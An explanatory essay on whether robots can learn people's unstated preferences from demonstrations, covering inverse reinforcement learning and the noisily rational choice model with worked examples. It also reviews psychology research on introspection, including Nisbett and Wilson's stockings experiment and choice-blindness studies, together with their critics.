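# Can a person's preferences be learned from what they show when they cannot put them into words?

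## Preferences people hold but cannot state

People can tell a robot what they want, show it, or do both. In learning from demonstration, a branch of robotics, a person performs a task and a program uses a recording of the performance to decide how the robot should behave. One common argument for this approach comes from psychology. People often misreport why they choose as they do, so the argument is that a robot would do better to go by their behaviour. This works only if their behaviour contains something their words leave out, in a form that a machine can extract.

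Someone teaching a robot arm to bring a mug of coffee across a desk might say "bring me the mug", then take hold of the arm and guide it around an open laptop instead of over it. Versions of this example appear throughout the field. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) begins with someone who asks for coffee without mentioning electronics. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) begin with a teacher who carries a cup past a laptop at a different distance each time.

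A preference is a person's ranking of outcomes, or of ways of doing something, as better or worse for their own purposes. A stated preference is what a person says they want, such as "Bring me the mug", or says mattered to them in a choice. A latent preference affects what a person does or how satisfied they are, but they have not stated it and perhaps cannot. For example, the person who asks for the mug may also want coffee kept away from their laptop. That preference concerns only the route, since the mug arrives whether or not it passes over the keyboard. *LIBERO-PeRM* (2026), a benchmark of 312 simulated robot tasks, separates completing a task from satisfying a preference for this reason.

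The guided curve is a demonstration, meaning a recorded performance of a task that a person gives a machine to learn from. The robot records it as a long series of positions and angles. Engineers reduce this series to features, which are measurable aspects of a situation or movement, such as the mug's tilt or its distance from the laptop. A reward function is a formula that turns features into a score and stands in for what the person wants. If the formula gives no weight to distance from the laptop, the robot's score doesn't improve when it keeps the mug away from the laptop.

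### Why a preference goes unstated

Any of four things could explain why the person at the desk didn't mention the laptop, and demonstrations work better for some than for others.

One reason people cannot state a preference is that introspection (learning about one's own mind by attending to it) does not reveal it, even though it affects what they do. Wilson and Dunn (2004), in *Self-Knowledge*, a review of the psychological research, argue that much of the mind is closed to introspection and that people make up plausible explanations instead, as shoppers did in a well-known experiment with stockings. Some of the evidence in the review directly favours showing over saying. People tend to overestimate the steepness of a hill when they estimate it in words, and joggers do so more after a long run, but tired joggers can still tilt a board to match the slope accurately.

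The findings Wilson and Dunn report on attitudes and motives are less convenient than those on the slope of a hill. They describe one account in which motives that people cannot report drive automatic behaviour, while the motives people do report guide deliberate, effortful behaviour. Guiding a robot arm to teach it is highly deliberate, so a demonstration may contain the preference that the person believes they have. A recording of them carrying their own coffee on an ordinary morning might be a better source. Simply asking the person whether the robot's conclusion is right would not be enough to check it.

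Demonstrations are most likely to work when a person knows what they want but cannot put it into words. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of driving, where a driver wants several things at once and it may be difficult to write down exactly how to trade them off. Most drivers can tell when a gap is too small, but few could say how many seconds a metre of clearance is worth. Preferences about touch are also hard to state, since "gently" does not specify a force. Words can still help once there is some behaviour to attach them to. *TacStyle* (2026), a method for robots that work by touch, may need users to label only a few styles, such as the gentlest and the most forceful, and fills in the range between them.

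In these cases the person can also watch the robot's attempt and ask for something softer. But they must be able to perform what they want, and someone with an unsteady hand will record the unsteadiness along with the preference. These preferences are also easy to overlook when testing robots. *LIBERO-PeRM* covers only preferences that people can put into language, so a good score on it is no evidence about preferences they cannot state.

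Often the person could say it perfectly well and does not think to. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked MBA students to write down every objective that was relevant to choosing a business school, a decision that these students had recently made for themselves. The students then saw a master list of 28 objectives, ticked the relevant ones, and marked which of those they had already written down. Across 62 usable responses they ticked 13.6 on average. They had produced 6.0 of these unaided and recognised the other 7.6 only on the list. A list invites ticks, so 7.6 may overstate what had really slipped their minds. The students' own rankings are harder to dismiss: 71% had missed at least one of their top five objectives, and 10% had missed the most important one. (Even so, they had thought of most of their top five without help.)

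A demonstration can capture an objective of this kind if the person keeps the mug clear of the laptop out of habit. It can also miss the objective for the same reason that the person's words did. The teacher whom Merker and colleagues describe is busy keeping the mug upright and avoiding collisions, so the distance from the laptop varies and the recordings contain no consistent distance to learn from. Asking usually takes less effort. *Improving the generation of decision objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010) found that people listed more objectives, of no lower quality, when they were given category names, or when they were warned that important objectives were missing and challenged to do better. Prompts can also improve demonstrations. When Merker and colleagues had 12 people give a real robot arm further demonstrations, these improved the learned reward function on average only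 if the request named the neglected feature.

Finally, a person may not have a preference yet. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* reviews evidence that people often form a preference while someone is asking for it or while they are choosing. In one study in a Las Vegas casino, players chose between two bets and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each. The safer bet offered 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips and one chance in 12 of losing 24. The riskier one offered two chances in 12 of winning 79 chips and ten of losing 5. Both are worth nine chips on average. Of the players who chose the safer bet, 87% put a higher price on the riskier one. Choosing and pricing should produce the same ranking, but here they produced opposite ones, and it is not obvious which a robot should learn. Economists tried for years to make the effect disappear before two teams succeeded,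 in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, so at least some preferences seem to settle with practice.

Someone with no settled view about how close a robot should come to a laptop will still guide its arm along some path when asked to teach it, and a program will still infer a preference from that path. The person may make the same inference. Wilson and Dunn describe someone who notices that they are on their fourth portion of clam dip and infers that they love it, when they are eating it because a grandmother keeps offering them more. Similarly, a person who moved the robot's arm wide of the laptop because the arm was stiff could watch the recording and sincerely conclude that they care about keeping it away from the laptop.

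### From a path to a preference

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for behaviour that scores well on it. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), posed it as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. The practical advantage, according to Arora and Doshi's (2018) survey of the field, is that nobody has to specify the reward function by hand.

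One path fits many reward functions. In the version of the scene in *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025), a curved path might mean that the robot should avoid the laptop, stay close to the person, do both, or simply move in curves. *Masked IRL* simulates preferences over five features (distance from the table, the laptop, the person and the person's face, plus the angle of the mug) and allows only three attitudes to each, which are to seek it, avoid it or ignore it. This gives 242 distinct preferences, even without differences in strength. To choose among the candidates, a program needs an assumption about how preferences produce behaviour.

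Perfect optimality is too strict an assumption, because a single clumsy movement would rule out the true preference. The usual replacement is the noisily rational model, on which people choose better options more often, with a probability that rises exponentially with the reward:

P(path | θ) ∝ exp(β θ · φ(path))

Here φ(path) (phi) is the list of the path's feature values, added up along its length. The weights θ (theta) measure how much each feature counts for the person, and a negative weight marks something to avoid. The dot means multiplying each feature value by its weight and adding the results, which gives the path's total reward. β (beta) measures how reliably the person picks the better option. When β is zero they choose at random, and as it grows they come close to always choosing the best. exp raises the number e, about 2.718, to the power in the brackets. P(path | θ) is the probability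 that a person with weights θ takes this path, and ∝ means "is proportional to". Dividing the right-hand side by its sum over all the available paths turns it into a probability.

Suppose the mug can take two paths. The direct path has a reward of −1, for the time it takes, and the detour has a reward of −2. The direct path also passes the laptop, which adds a further −3, but only if the person cares about the laptop. β is 1.

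| | Reward of direct path | Reward of detour | Probability of detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person does not care | −1 | −2 | 0.27 |
| Person cares | −4 | −2 | 0.88 |

The 0.27 is exp(−2) divided by exp(−1) + exp(−2), and the 0.88 is exp(−2) divided by exp(−4) + exp(−2). The robot starts with a 50% probability that the person cares. After it observes one detour, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.27), or about 77%. A second detour raises this to about 91%. If the person had taken the direct path the first time, the probability would have dropped to 14%.

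If there is no laptop in the scene, the extra cost of 3 never arises. The detour then has a probability of 0.27 whether or not the person cares, and the robot's belief stays at 50% however many demonstrations it receives. An inattentive teacher creates the same problem even when the laptop is present. Merker and colleagues give each feature its own β, which represents how consistently the teacher attends to that feature in the demonstrations. The formula multiplies this β by the feature's weight, so a person who does not care (weight zero) and a person who was not attending (β zero) produce identical paths, and more demonstrations of the same kind will not distinguish them.

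The percentages also depend on β, which the robot does not observe. If β is 3, which describes a more careful demonstrator, a single detour raises the belief from 50% to about 95%. If β is zero, the detour does not change the belief. Data cannot determine β and the costs separately, because halving every cost and doubling β gives the same probabilities. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) follows the usual convention of fixing the scale at 1 and measuring all rewards in those units.

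*LESS is More* (2020) traces the exponential model of choice to mathematical psychology and to R. Duncan Luce's choice axiom, under which the relative odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on what else is available. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) adds two justifications. The same formula follows if people perceive the value of each option with random error that has a Gumbel distribution. It also follows if we assume that people do nearly as well, on average, as the best option would allow, and assume as little else about them as possible.

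These reasons make the model natural, but they don't show that it is true of people. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (2024) describes the model's mismatch with actual human behaviour as a bottleneck for programs that interact with people. Luce's axiom also makes the model sensitive to trivial changes in the options. If the desk example gains a second detour, a millimetre from the first and just as long, the model predicts more detours from everyone, and seeing one detour raises the belief to only 69% instead of 77%. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes clear that the whole method rests on an assumed link between preferences and behaviour, so a wrong assumption can lead to the wrong preference being inferred.

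### Copying, performing well, and finding out

Not every robot needs to go through this calculation. It depends on what its owner wants from the demonstrations.

The least demanding aim is to copy the behaviour. Imitation learning trains a machine to reproduce demonstrated actions without inferring their purpose. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning, the program learns to match the person's action in each recorded situation. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe this as "Just copy what the teacher does". They list simplicity as its advantage and a lack of robustness as its main drawback, because the training covers only a limited range of situations. For example, a robot that has learned only the curved path a person takes to carry coffee around a laptop may carry the coffee over the laptop if someone moves it to the other side of the desk.

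A robot can instead aim to perform well by the person's own standard. With Abbeel and Ng's method, the robot's performance comes close to the expert's, as measured by the expert's unknown reward function, even though the program may never recover that function. The formula above suggests how this is possible. Reward is weights times features, so if the robot's paths match the person's in average feature totals (length, closeness to the laptop, tilt), they earn the same reward whatever the weights are.

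Recovering the preference itself is harder. Suppose the laptop has always stood next to a vase, and every demonstration avoids both. A robot that has learned to avoid the vase performs as well as one that has learned to avoid the laptop, until someone moves the vase to a shelf. In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir distinguished learning how to act from learning the rewards for their own sake. Their method gives a probability for each candidate reward function, where others return a single best guess. The 77% in the mug example is one such probability. With the laptop and vase, the method would split the probability between the two objects, and more demonstrations that avoid both would not change the split. To find out which object the person wants it to avoid, the robot needs a demonstration with the two apart, or a person who can say which it is.

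## Shoppers who could not say why they chose

Asking a person whether the robot should avoid the laptop or the vase works only if the person answers correctly. The stockings experiment that Wilson and Dunn mention is a common reason to doubt that people can. Nisbett and Wilson reported it in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), along with several other small experiments and a long review of earlier research. Their title reverses the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that "we can know more than we can tell", which is about skills that people can perform but not describe. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people also describe causes of their own behaviour that they cannot observe.

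### The experiments

Under the guise of a consumer survey, interviewers showed passers-by four identical pairs of nylon stockings, asked which was the best quality, and then asked why they had chosen it. The 52 participants chose the right-most pair over the left-most by almost four to one, but none of them mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewer asked directly whether position might have affected their choice, nearly all of them denied it, usually with a worried glance, as if they had misunderstood the question or "were dealing with a madman".

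A similar study with 378 people and four different nightgowns also found that people chose the right-most garment more often than chance would predict. Nisbett and Wilson noticed the effect of position by accident, while trying and failing to influence people's choices through the smell of the garments. The four-to-one ratio rests on fewer than 52 people, since it leaves out everyone who chose one of the two middle pairs. In 1978 Wilson and Nisbett described four similar experiments and again found people's reports highly inaccurate, but this is not independent confirmation, because it comes from the same two researchers.

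In another of the 1977 experiments, 81 male students memorised a list of word pairs and then answered questions such as "name a detergent". The researchers had chosen some of the pairs to bring a particular answer to mind. They expected "ocean-moon", for example, to make students more likely to say "Tide". All eight of these pairs made the target answer more common, raising its frequency from 10% to 20% on average. When the researchers asked the students why they had given each answer, the students almost never mentioned the word pairs, although nearly all of them could still recall nearly all of the list. They said Tide was the best-known detergent, their mother used it, or they liked the box.

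When asked specifically, about a third of the students did agree that the word pairs had probably affected them. For each answer, Nisbett and Wilson divided the number who said this by their estimate of how many students the pair had really influenced. The ratio ranged from zero, meaning nobody reported the influence, to 244%, meaning more than twice as many students reported an influence as were estimated to have experienced one.

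It is also hard to call any single explanation wrong based on these figures. If 10% of students say "Tide" without a prompt and 20% say it with one, about half of the prompted students who said it would have said it anyway. "My mother uses Tide" may be the correct explanation for them. It may also be partly correct for the others, if the word pair only worked on people who already had Tide at home.

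People also made the opposite mistake and credited things with effects they did not have. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some students read a version without a description of the baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to the emotional impact students reported, but 86% of those who read it said it had increased the impact. In another experiment, a power saw ran in the corridor while students watched a documentary. The noise had no detectable effect on their ratings of the film, but 55% of those who heard it said it had lowered at least one rating. A robot that relied on explanations like these would learn to attend to things that make no difference.

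Whether these people simply lacked the words, as drivers do when they judge a gap, matters for the argument that robots should learn from demonstrations. Nisbett and Wilson designed their studies to rule out that explanation. All but two of the influences they tested were verbal, such as a word pair or a paragraph, so anyone who noticed the influence could have named it. The position of a pair of stockings isn't verbal, but the shoppers could easily have said "it was the one on the right", and they gave a different explanation.

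None of this shows how often people are wrong in everyday life, because Nisbett and Wilson say they picked situations in which they expected people to be mistaken. They also admit that they were bad at picking them, and their predictions were about as inaccurate as their subjects' reports. Most of the things they expected to influence people had no effect, and many that they expected to have no influence turned out to matter.

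### Reasons that anyone could give

Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their judgements by working out which causes would be plausible, rather than by observing the actual causes. Someone who says they enjoyed a party because they liked the people there may not have examined their own enjoyment. They may have asked themselves why people generally enjoy parties, then checked that nobody they strongly disliked was there. Similarly, a stocking's knit or sheerness sounds like a reason to like it, but its position on a table does not.

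A confabulation is a sincere but mistaken explanation of what caused one's own behaviour. According to Nisbett and Wilson's theory, people produce confabulations and correct explanations by the same method. They are right when the real cause was noticeable and plausible, and there were few other plausible causes. For example, people know why they dislike a stranger who walks up and hits them.

The theory has a consequence that can be tested. An outsider who shares a person's general beliefs about what causes what should be able to explain that person's judgement equally well without having made it. Nisbett and a colleague, Nancy Bellows, asked women to read a long file about a woman applying for a job as a counsellor in a crisis centre. Five details varied between files:

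- whether the file described the applicant as physically attractive
- whether it described her academic record as superb
- whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk
- whether she had been in a serious car accident
- whether the reader expected to meet her

The readers judged how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible the applicant was, and said how each detail had affected each judgement. The researchers could calculate a detail's actual effect by comparing judgements of files with and without it. Another group, the observers, never saw a file and only answered questions such as how knowing that someone was attractive would influence how much they liked her.

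The table gives the correlations. A correlation of 1 means two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

| Judgement | Readers' reports with observers' guesses | Readers' reports with actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The readers explained their judgements of intelligence very accurately, but the observers' guesses were also very accurate, correlating at 0.98 with the actual effects. Nisbett and Wilson attributed this to the culture's clear rules about what counts as a sign of intelligence, which anyone can recite. They concluded that an accurate report is evidence of introspection only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess.

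That standard suits a psychologist studying introspection, but a robot doesn't need one so strict. Nisbett and Wilson expect car mechanics to describe fairly accurately how they weigh signs of ignition trouble against signs of carburettor trouble, because mechanics have learned rules for doing it. A robot could use a mechanic's description whether it came from introspection or was remembered from training.

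Nisbett and Wilson also accepted that people know what they are attending to and what they currently feel, and that they know more than an observer does about their own emotions, evaluations and plans. The evidence in the article is almost entirely about the reasons people give for their judgements and choices, so it doesn't contradict a shopper who says they want sheer stockings.

### Whether the shoppers were wrong

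Johansson, Hall and colleagues, who study people who defend choices they never made, wrote in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006) that Nisbett and Wilson's article was perhaps the most cited in the recent history of consciousness studies, but that no programme of experiments had continued its work. Nisbett and Wilson were themselves its first critics. They acknowledged that the shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and that some of their subjects may have been right to say that something else mattered more.

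In a 1978 reply, Smith and Miller objected that Nisbett and Wilson had stated their position so that no evidence could refute it. The objection has some force, since Nisbett and Wilson attributed accurate reports to a lucky use of general beliefs. But the comparison with observers could refute their position, because a person whose reports were consistently better than an observer's would have to be drawing on more than general beliefs. Smith and Miller thought the data already contained such evidence. They criticised the statistical tests in several of the studies, and when they reanalysed the experiment with the job applicant, they found clear signs that the readers did have access to their own mental processes.

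The correlations in the table are weak evidence even without a reanalysis. Each one uses only five pairs of averages, one pair for each detail. By the usual formula, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.14 based on five pairs runs from about −0.85 to 0.91, which is most of the possible range from −1 to 1.

Averaging also hides private knowledge. If each reader's report combined a belief that everyone shares with some insight into her own reactions, the individual insights would tend to cancel out across many readers. That would leave the shared belief, which the observers also held. We would therefore expect the close match between readers and observers whether or not readers had some introspective access.

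In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) accepted most of the findings but thought the researchers had asked the wrong questions. On their account, people can report information they attended to if it is still in short-term memory or they can retrieve it from long-term memory. If they never attended to it, or no longer remember it, they have to guess when asked about it. Reports are most reliable when people think aloud during a task, or when someone asks immediately afterwards what they remember of it. "Why did you do that?" is a poor question by this standard, because a person can answer it without consulting their memory.

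Some causes are also impossible to remember. If position affected the choice, people would have chosen differently had the stockings been in another order, but each shopper saw only one order, once. The researchers found the effect by adding up the choices of many people, which no individual shopper had seen. Ericsson and Simon make this point about experiments that compare groups given different treatments, where subjects cannot remember why they behaved differently from people they never met.

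Another of their complaints, that most of the studies in the review left too long a gap between the task and the question, is less convincing here. The shoppers explained their choice as soon as they announced it, and the students explained their word associations immediately after finishing them.

Nisbett and Wilson also disagreed with Ericsson and Simon about a 1931 experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier. He hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for a person to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. When people were stuck, he casually set one cord swinging. Typically within 45 seconds they tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum, but fewer than a third of them said that the hint had helped. Nisbett and Wilson doubted even those reports, because some people had also seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, which he had shown to be useless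 as a hint, and all of them credited that instead of the swinging cord. Ericsson and Simon pointed out that the people who didn't remember the hint described the solution as arriving in a single step, while everyone who described more than one step reported the hint. This fits their view that people can report the intermediate stages of their thinking when there are any to remember, but it does not explain why people credited the useless hint.

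Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, questioned whether position caused the shoppers' choices. The shoppers may have worked from left to right with a rule such as "if the next pair is as good as the last, take the next one". In that case, the interviewer asked them about position when it had played no part in their thinking. Nisbett and Wilson had considered a similar explanation, that people carried over the habit of shopping around and held off choosing the garments they saw first.

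This kind of explanation can account for the observed ratio. Suppose a shopper compares the two left-most pairs, cannot tell them apart, and keeps either one with equal probability. They compare the pair they kept with the third pair in the same way, and then with the fourth. The right-most pair is only in the last comparison, so the shopper ends up with it half the time. They end up with the left-most pair only if they keep it in all three comparisons, which happens one time in eight (½ × ½ × ½). The shopper is therefore four times as likely to end up with the right-most pair as the left-most, even with no preference for the right in any comparison.

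There's no record that the shoppers did exactly this, but if they did, their explanations look better. People can feel a slight difference between two things that are the same. A shopper who felt one in the last comparison could truthfully say that they chose the fourth pair because it felt finer. That would correctly explain their choice, even though the pair was no finer than the others. Shanks and Newell make a related distinction between immediate and remote causes in *The Primacy of Conscious Decision Making*, in their reply to commentators. Someone may eat spinach because they believe it is healthy, having forgotten that they got the belief from their mother. The belief explains the choice, and they can report it. Similarly, the order of the stockings might have led to a belief about quality, which the shopper then reported.

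Shanks and Newell concede that people may construct an explanation after a decision and that it's hard to show that a reported belief caused anything. Sher and Winkielman (2014) also thought the original article understated the evidence for unconscious influences. The experiment therefore did not rule out the left-to-right explanation.

In a commentary on the article by Newell and Shanks, a philosopher raises a different problem. The four pairs of stockings were identical, so shoppers had no good reason to prefer one, and any reason they gave would be wrong. The philosopher compares this to testing colour vision in dim light and concluding that people are bad at seeing colours. People might introspect well when they have reasons for what they do, and guess only when they have none.

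This is a good reason not to generalise from the stockings, and later experiments on options with real differences have found people much more accurate about their own priorities. The objection is weaker for the nightgowns, which differed from each other. The shoppers had real reasons they could have given, and position still affected their choices without anyone mentioning it. But position may have been a small influence alongside reasons that they reported correctly.

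The most recent of these criticisms, *Telling Just What We Know* (*Philosophy*, 2025), argues that sceptics have misunderstood what introspection is supposed to reveal. On its account, position causes the decision process but is not part of it, so people can fail to notice it without failing at introspection. The article also distinguishes introspection from explaining a choice afterwards, which involves reasoning and looking back. Both distinctions are reasonable and defend introspection against the sceptics, but they make it less useful to someone who wants explanations. An interviewer who asks a customer why they bought something will still get an answer based on reasoning and memory.

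### What a machine would learn from the stockings

A researcher who distrusts the shoppers' explanations might prefer to learn from their choices. The noisily rational model described earlier makes it easy to work out what a program would conclude. The pairs are identical, so every feature of the stockings cancels out and only position is left. Let θ be the weight that the program gives to being at the right-hand end instead of the left, and fix β at 1. The model then requires:

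P(right) / P(left) = exp(θ) = 4

so θ = ln 4, or about 1.39. (ln is the natural logarithm, which reverses exp.) The program has no way to mark this number as an accident. It enters the reward function like any other weight, as something the shoppers want.

Suppose the program had learned from other purchases that each extra dollar in price lowers the reward by 1. It would then estimate that shoppers would pay up to $1.39 more for the same stockings at the right-hand end of the table. A larger survey would not correct this error, because if 52,000 people chose in the same proportions, the program would produce the same figure with less uncertainty.

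If the same pair was always on the right and the program recorded only which pair people chose, not its position, the program would rate that pair as better than the others. The shoppers also believed it was better. Checking their choices against their explanations would therefore seem to confirm a false belief about the stockings.

Shuffling the pairs between customers solves this part of the problem, because each pair is then on the right equally often and position no longer favours one of them. The program can also give position a separate weight from quality, but it still has to decide whether to act on that weight. Someone with a sore left shoulder might want things on their right, and their choices could look exactly like the shoppers' choices.

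Different experiments could distinguish some of the explanations. With only two pairs on the table, a program that had learned a weight of 1.39 for the right-hand end would predict that 80% of people choose the right-hand pair. If people instead compared the pairs from left to right and were equally likely to keep either, 50% would choose it. Recording the order in which people handled the stockings would also help, because if they compare pairs in sequence, shoppers who start from the right should tend to end up with a pair on the left.

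Asking people could also help, if the question is about what they want and not what caused their choice. Virtually all of the shoppers denied that position had affected them. Many were probably wrong about the cause, but their answer was probably accurate about what they wanted from a pair of stockings. A robot that bought stockings for them should ignore the weight of 1.39, and the best evidence for ignoring it is what the shoppers said.

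## People who defended choices they had not made

Nobody could prove that any one student in the word-pair experiment was wrong to say "my mother uses Tide". Johansson, Hall and colleagues, mostly at Lund University in Sweden, got round this problem by asking people to explain choices they had not made. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), they showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. Sometimes they used a card trick to hand over the rejected face, then asked the person why they had chosen it. Most people gave a reason. The researchers called this effect choice blindness.

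### The card trick

Each person saw 15 pairs of photographs of faces. The experimenter held up a pair, the person pointed to one photograph, and the experimenter laid both face down and slid a card across the table for the person to pick up. For three of the pairs, the experimenter had hidden a second card behind each photograph, showing the other face. He slid the hidden card across and covered the original with his sleeve, so the person received the face they had not chosen. The person saw neither face for about two seconds. On these three trials, and on three without a swap for comparison, the person explained their choice immediately after picking up the card.

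Two people saw how the trick worked because the experimenter performed it badly. The other 118 experienced 354 swaps and noticed 46 of them (13%) immediately. Afterwards, the researchers asked everyone increasingly specific questions, then described the trick and asked whether they had noticed anything like it. Those who said yes could look through their pictures and pick out the swapped ones. Counting both the immediate detections and these later picks, even from people who also picked pictures that were never swapped, participants detected no more than 26% of the swaps.

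Each person had two seconds, five seconds or unlimited time to look at each pair of faces. Those with unlimited time noticed more swaps, but they immediately noticed no more than 27%, even when the faces were fairly dissimilar. The similarity of the faces made no detectable difference to how many swaps people noticed, which is surprising if they were just confusing two women who looked alike. Of the people who noticed nothing, 84% said they would have noticed a swap if there had been one.

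The effect extends beyond faces. The same group set up a tasting stall in a supermarket, asked shoppers to choose between two jams or two teas, and secretly switched the samples before the shoppers tried their choice again and explained it. Shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches. Even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they caught no more than a fifth of the switches at the time and fewer than half overall.

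### Explanations of real and swapped choices

Some of the explanations cannot have been true. A person who had chosen a dark-haired woman and received a blonde one might say that they loved blondes. Other people revealed the reason for their original choice, for example by praising the smile of a woman who looked solemn in the photograph they were given. Many remarks, such as "she has a nice face", could have applied to either photograph.

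Johansson and colleagues asked independent raters, who didn't know which choices were real, to score each explanation for emotion, detail and certainty. The researchers found no difference in these scores between explanations of real and swapped choices. People questioned their own motives more often after a swap, but did so in only 5% of those explanations.

In their 2006 article, Johansson and colleagues searched more thoroughly for a difference. They repeated the trick with another 80 people and, for some of the explanations, encouraged them to keep talking for up to a minute. They obtained 228 usable explanations of real choices and 163 of undetected swaps, and compared them on more than 30 measures, including pauses, laughter, tense and hedges such as "I suppose".

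The researchers found two small differences, both in the longer explanations. People explaining a real choice used more nouns (8.9% of their words, against 7.8%) and more positive adjectives (4.7% against 3.7%). With so many comparisons, chance alone will often produce a couple of differences like these. Neither was statistically significant after the standard correction for this, and neither appeared in the 2005 recordings. Using the same methods, the researchers found more than 20 differences between men and women, so the methods could detect some differences.

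Similar wording in the explanations of real choices and of choices people had not made is weak evidence that people also invent their explanations of real choices, which the 2005 article raises as a radical interpretation. In both cases the person was looking at a photograph while they talked. Someone who likes the eyes in a photograph will describe them in much the same way whether or not the eyes were the reason for their choice. In a reply to critics, the researchers claimed only that people may sometimes confabulate about some kinds of decision.

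### Noticing without saying so

In a commentary on the 2006 article, James Moore and Patrick Haggard argued that the choices did not matter to the participants, who might have found it easier to make up a reason than to accept that their action had gone wrong. They added that participants may have suspected a swap and not wanted to tell the experimenter. The Lund group replied that many of the nearly 500 people they had tested were astonished to learn about the trick, and that it would be very odd for people to notice a swap, hide it, and then claim that they would have noticed one.

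In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi and colleagues (2025) tested the second objection directly. Their participants chose between pictures on a computer. In eight of the 30 trials, the computer then displayed the rejected picture for five seconds and asked them to explain why they had chosen it. Afterwards the researchers told everyone about the swaps and asked them to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet of all 30. In the 2005 experiment, only people who said they had noticed something were asked to do this.

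One experiment used colour photographs with varied content, and the other used black-and-white faces like those in the Lund studies.

| | Colour photographs | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 41 | 23 |
| Swaps reported at the time | 185 of 328 (56%) | 110 of 184 (60%) |
| Reported swaps picked out afterwards | 86% | 53% |
| Unreported swaps picked out afterwards | 115 of 138 (83%) | 20 of 68 (29%) |
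| Unswapped pairs picked out by mistake | 3% | 9% |

When the photographs were in colour, people identified the swaps they had not reported almost as often as those they had reported. Some may have worked out the swaps by looking at the sheet and seeing which picture they would have chosen. But 30 of the 41 had already mentioned the changes when asked whether they had noticed anything special, before the researchers revealed anything.

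The result for faces is harder to interpret, because people also forgot many of the swaps they had reported. If people are as likely to remember a swap they noticed silently as one they reported, and pick out a swap they missed only as often as an unswapped pair, then they noticed (29 − 9) / (53 − 9), or about 45%, of the swaps they didn't report. The same calculation for colour photographs gives about 96%. On these assumptions, people did miss many of the swapped faces, but far fewer than their reports at the time suggest.

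Ten people in the colour-photograph experiment never reported a swap while it was happening. Nine of them later said they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment, and eight said they had made up reasons for the picture on the screen. The people who made up reasons knew they had chosen the other picture, so they were not confabulating. Others thought they had pressed the wrong key. Offering a better chance of entering a raffle for €50 vouchers did not detectably change how often people reported swaps, although both groups already said they were highly motivated.

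The researchers also measured people's pupils, which widen with surprise. Pupils were wider after swaps than after ordinary trials, even when people did not report the swap at the time. This is evidence that their brains had registered the swap, but it doesn't show that they were aware of it. In 2013, the Lund group had argued the opposite, citing a then-unpublished study in which undetected swaps had no effect on pupil size. According to Grassi and colleagues, the same five researchers did find wider pupils after unreported swaps in a 2023 paper, and attributed this to mental effort.

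This doesn't settle what happened in the original card trick. A computer that shows the wrong picture could have a fault, but a person who picks up a card has just watched someone hand it to them, so they have more reason to believe it is the one they chose. It is also more awkward to accuse the experimenter of cheating. Also, people in the colour-photograph experiment had to guess which picture had scored higher in a photography competition, so they may not have preferred the one they chose.

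Prompting people to examine their choice also seems to help them notice a swap. Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings*, repeated the Lund procedure but had an expert help people describe some of their choices before showing them the swapped face. With this help, people detected 80% of swaps. Petitmengin and colleagues conclude that people are usually unaware of how they decide, but can become aware of it through specific mental acts. Another possible explanation is that describing a choice carefully makes the chosen face easier to remember.

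### Whether choosing changes preferences

If someone accepts a face they did not choose and explains why they like it, they might go on to prefer it. Psychologists have claimed since the 1950s that choosing can change preferences in this way. In the usual experiment, people rate a set of items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The rating of the chosen item tends to go up and that of the rejected one down.

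In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) describe a statistical objection that Chen and Risen published in 2010. Ratings are imprecise, so two items with the same rating may not be equally liked. Suppose someone rates one painting 7 out of 10 on average and another 5, but one day gives both a 6. If asked to choose, they will probably pick the first. If they rate both again, the ratings will probably be closer to 7 and 5. The gap then grows from zero towards two without any change in what they like, and the researcher learns from the choice only which way the gap was likely to grow.

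Chen and Risen asked people to rate paintings twice and choose afterwards. The ratings still moved apart in the direction of the choice, which could not have caused the change because it had not yet happened. The older experiments therefore could not show how much of the change came from choosing. A 2013 meta-analysis of four studies designed to avoid this problem found a small average effect of 0.26 standard deviations.

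Experimenters can control what people believe they chose, so that the choice doesn't reflect their existing tastes. In one experiment, people "chose" between holiday destinations that had supposedly flashed up too quickly to see, when only meaningless symbols had appeared. They still raised their ratings of the destinations they believed they had chosen, and a follow-up study found some of these changes up to three years later. Critics replied that picking between invisible options is too different from ordinary choosing to tell us much about it.

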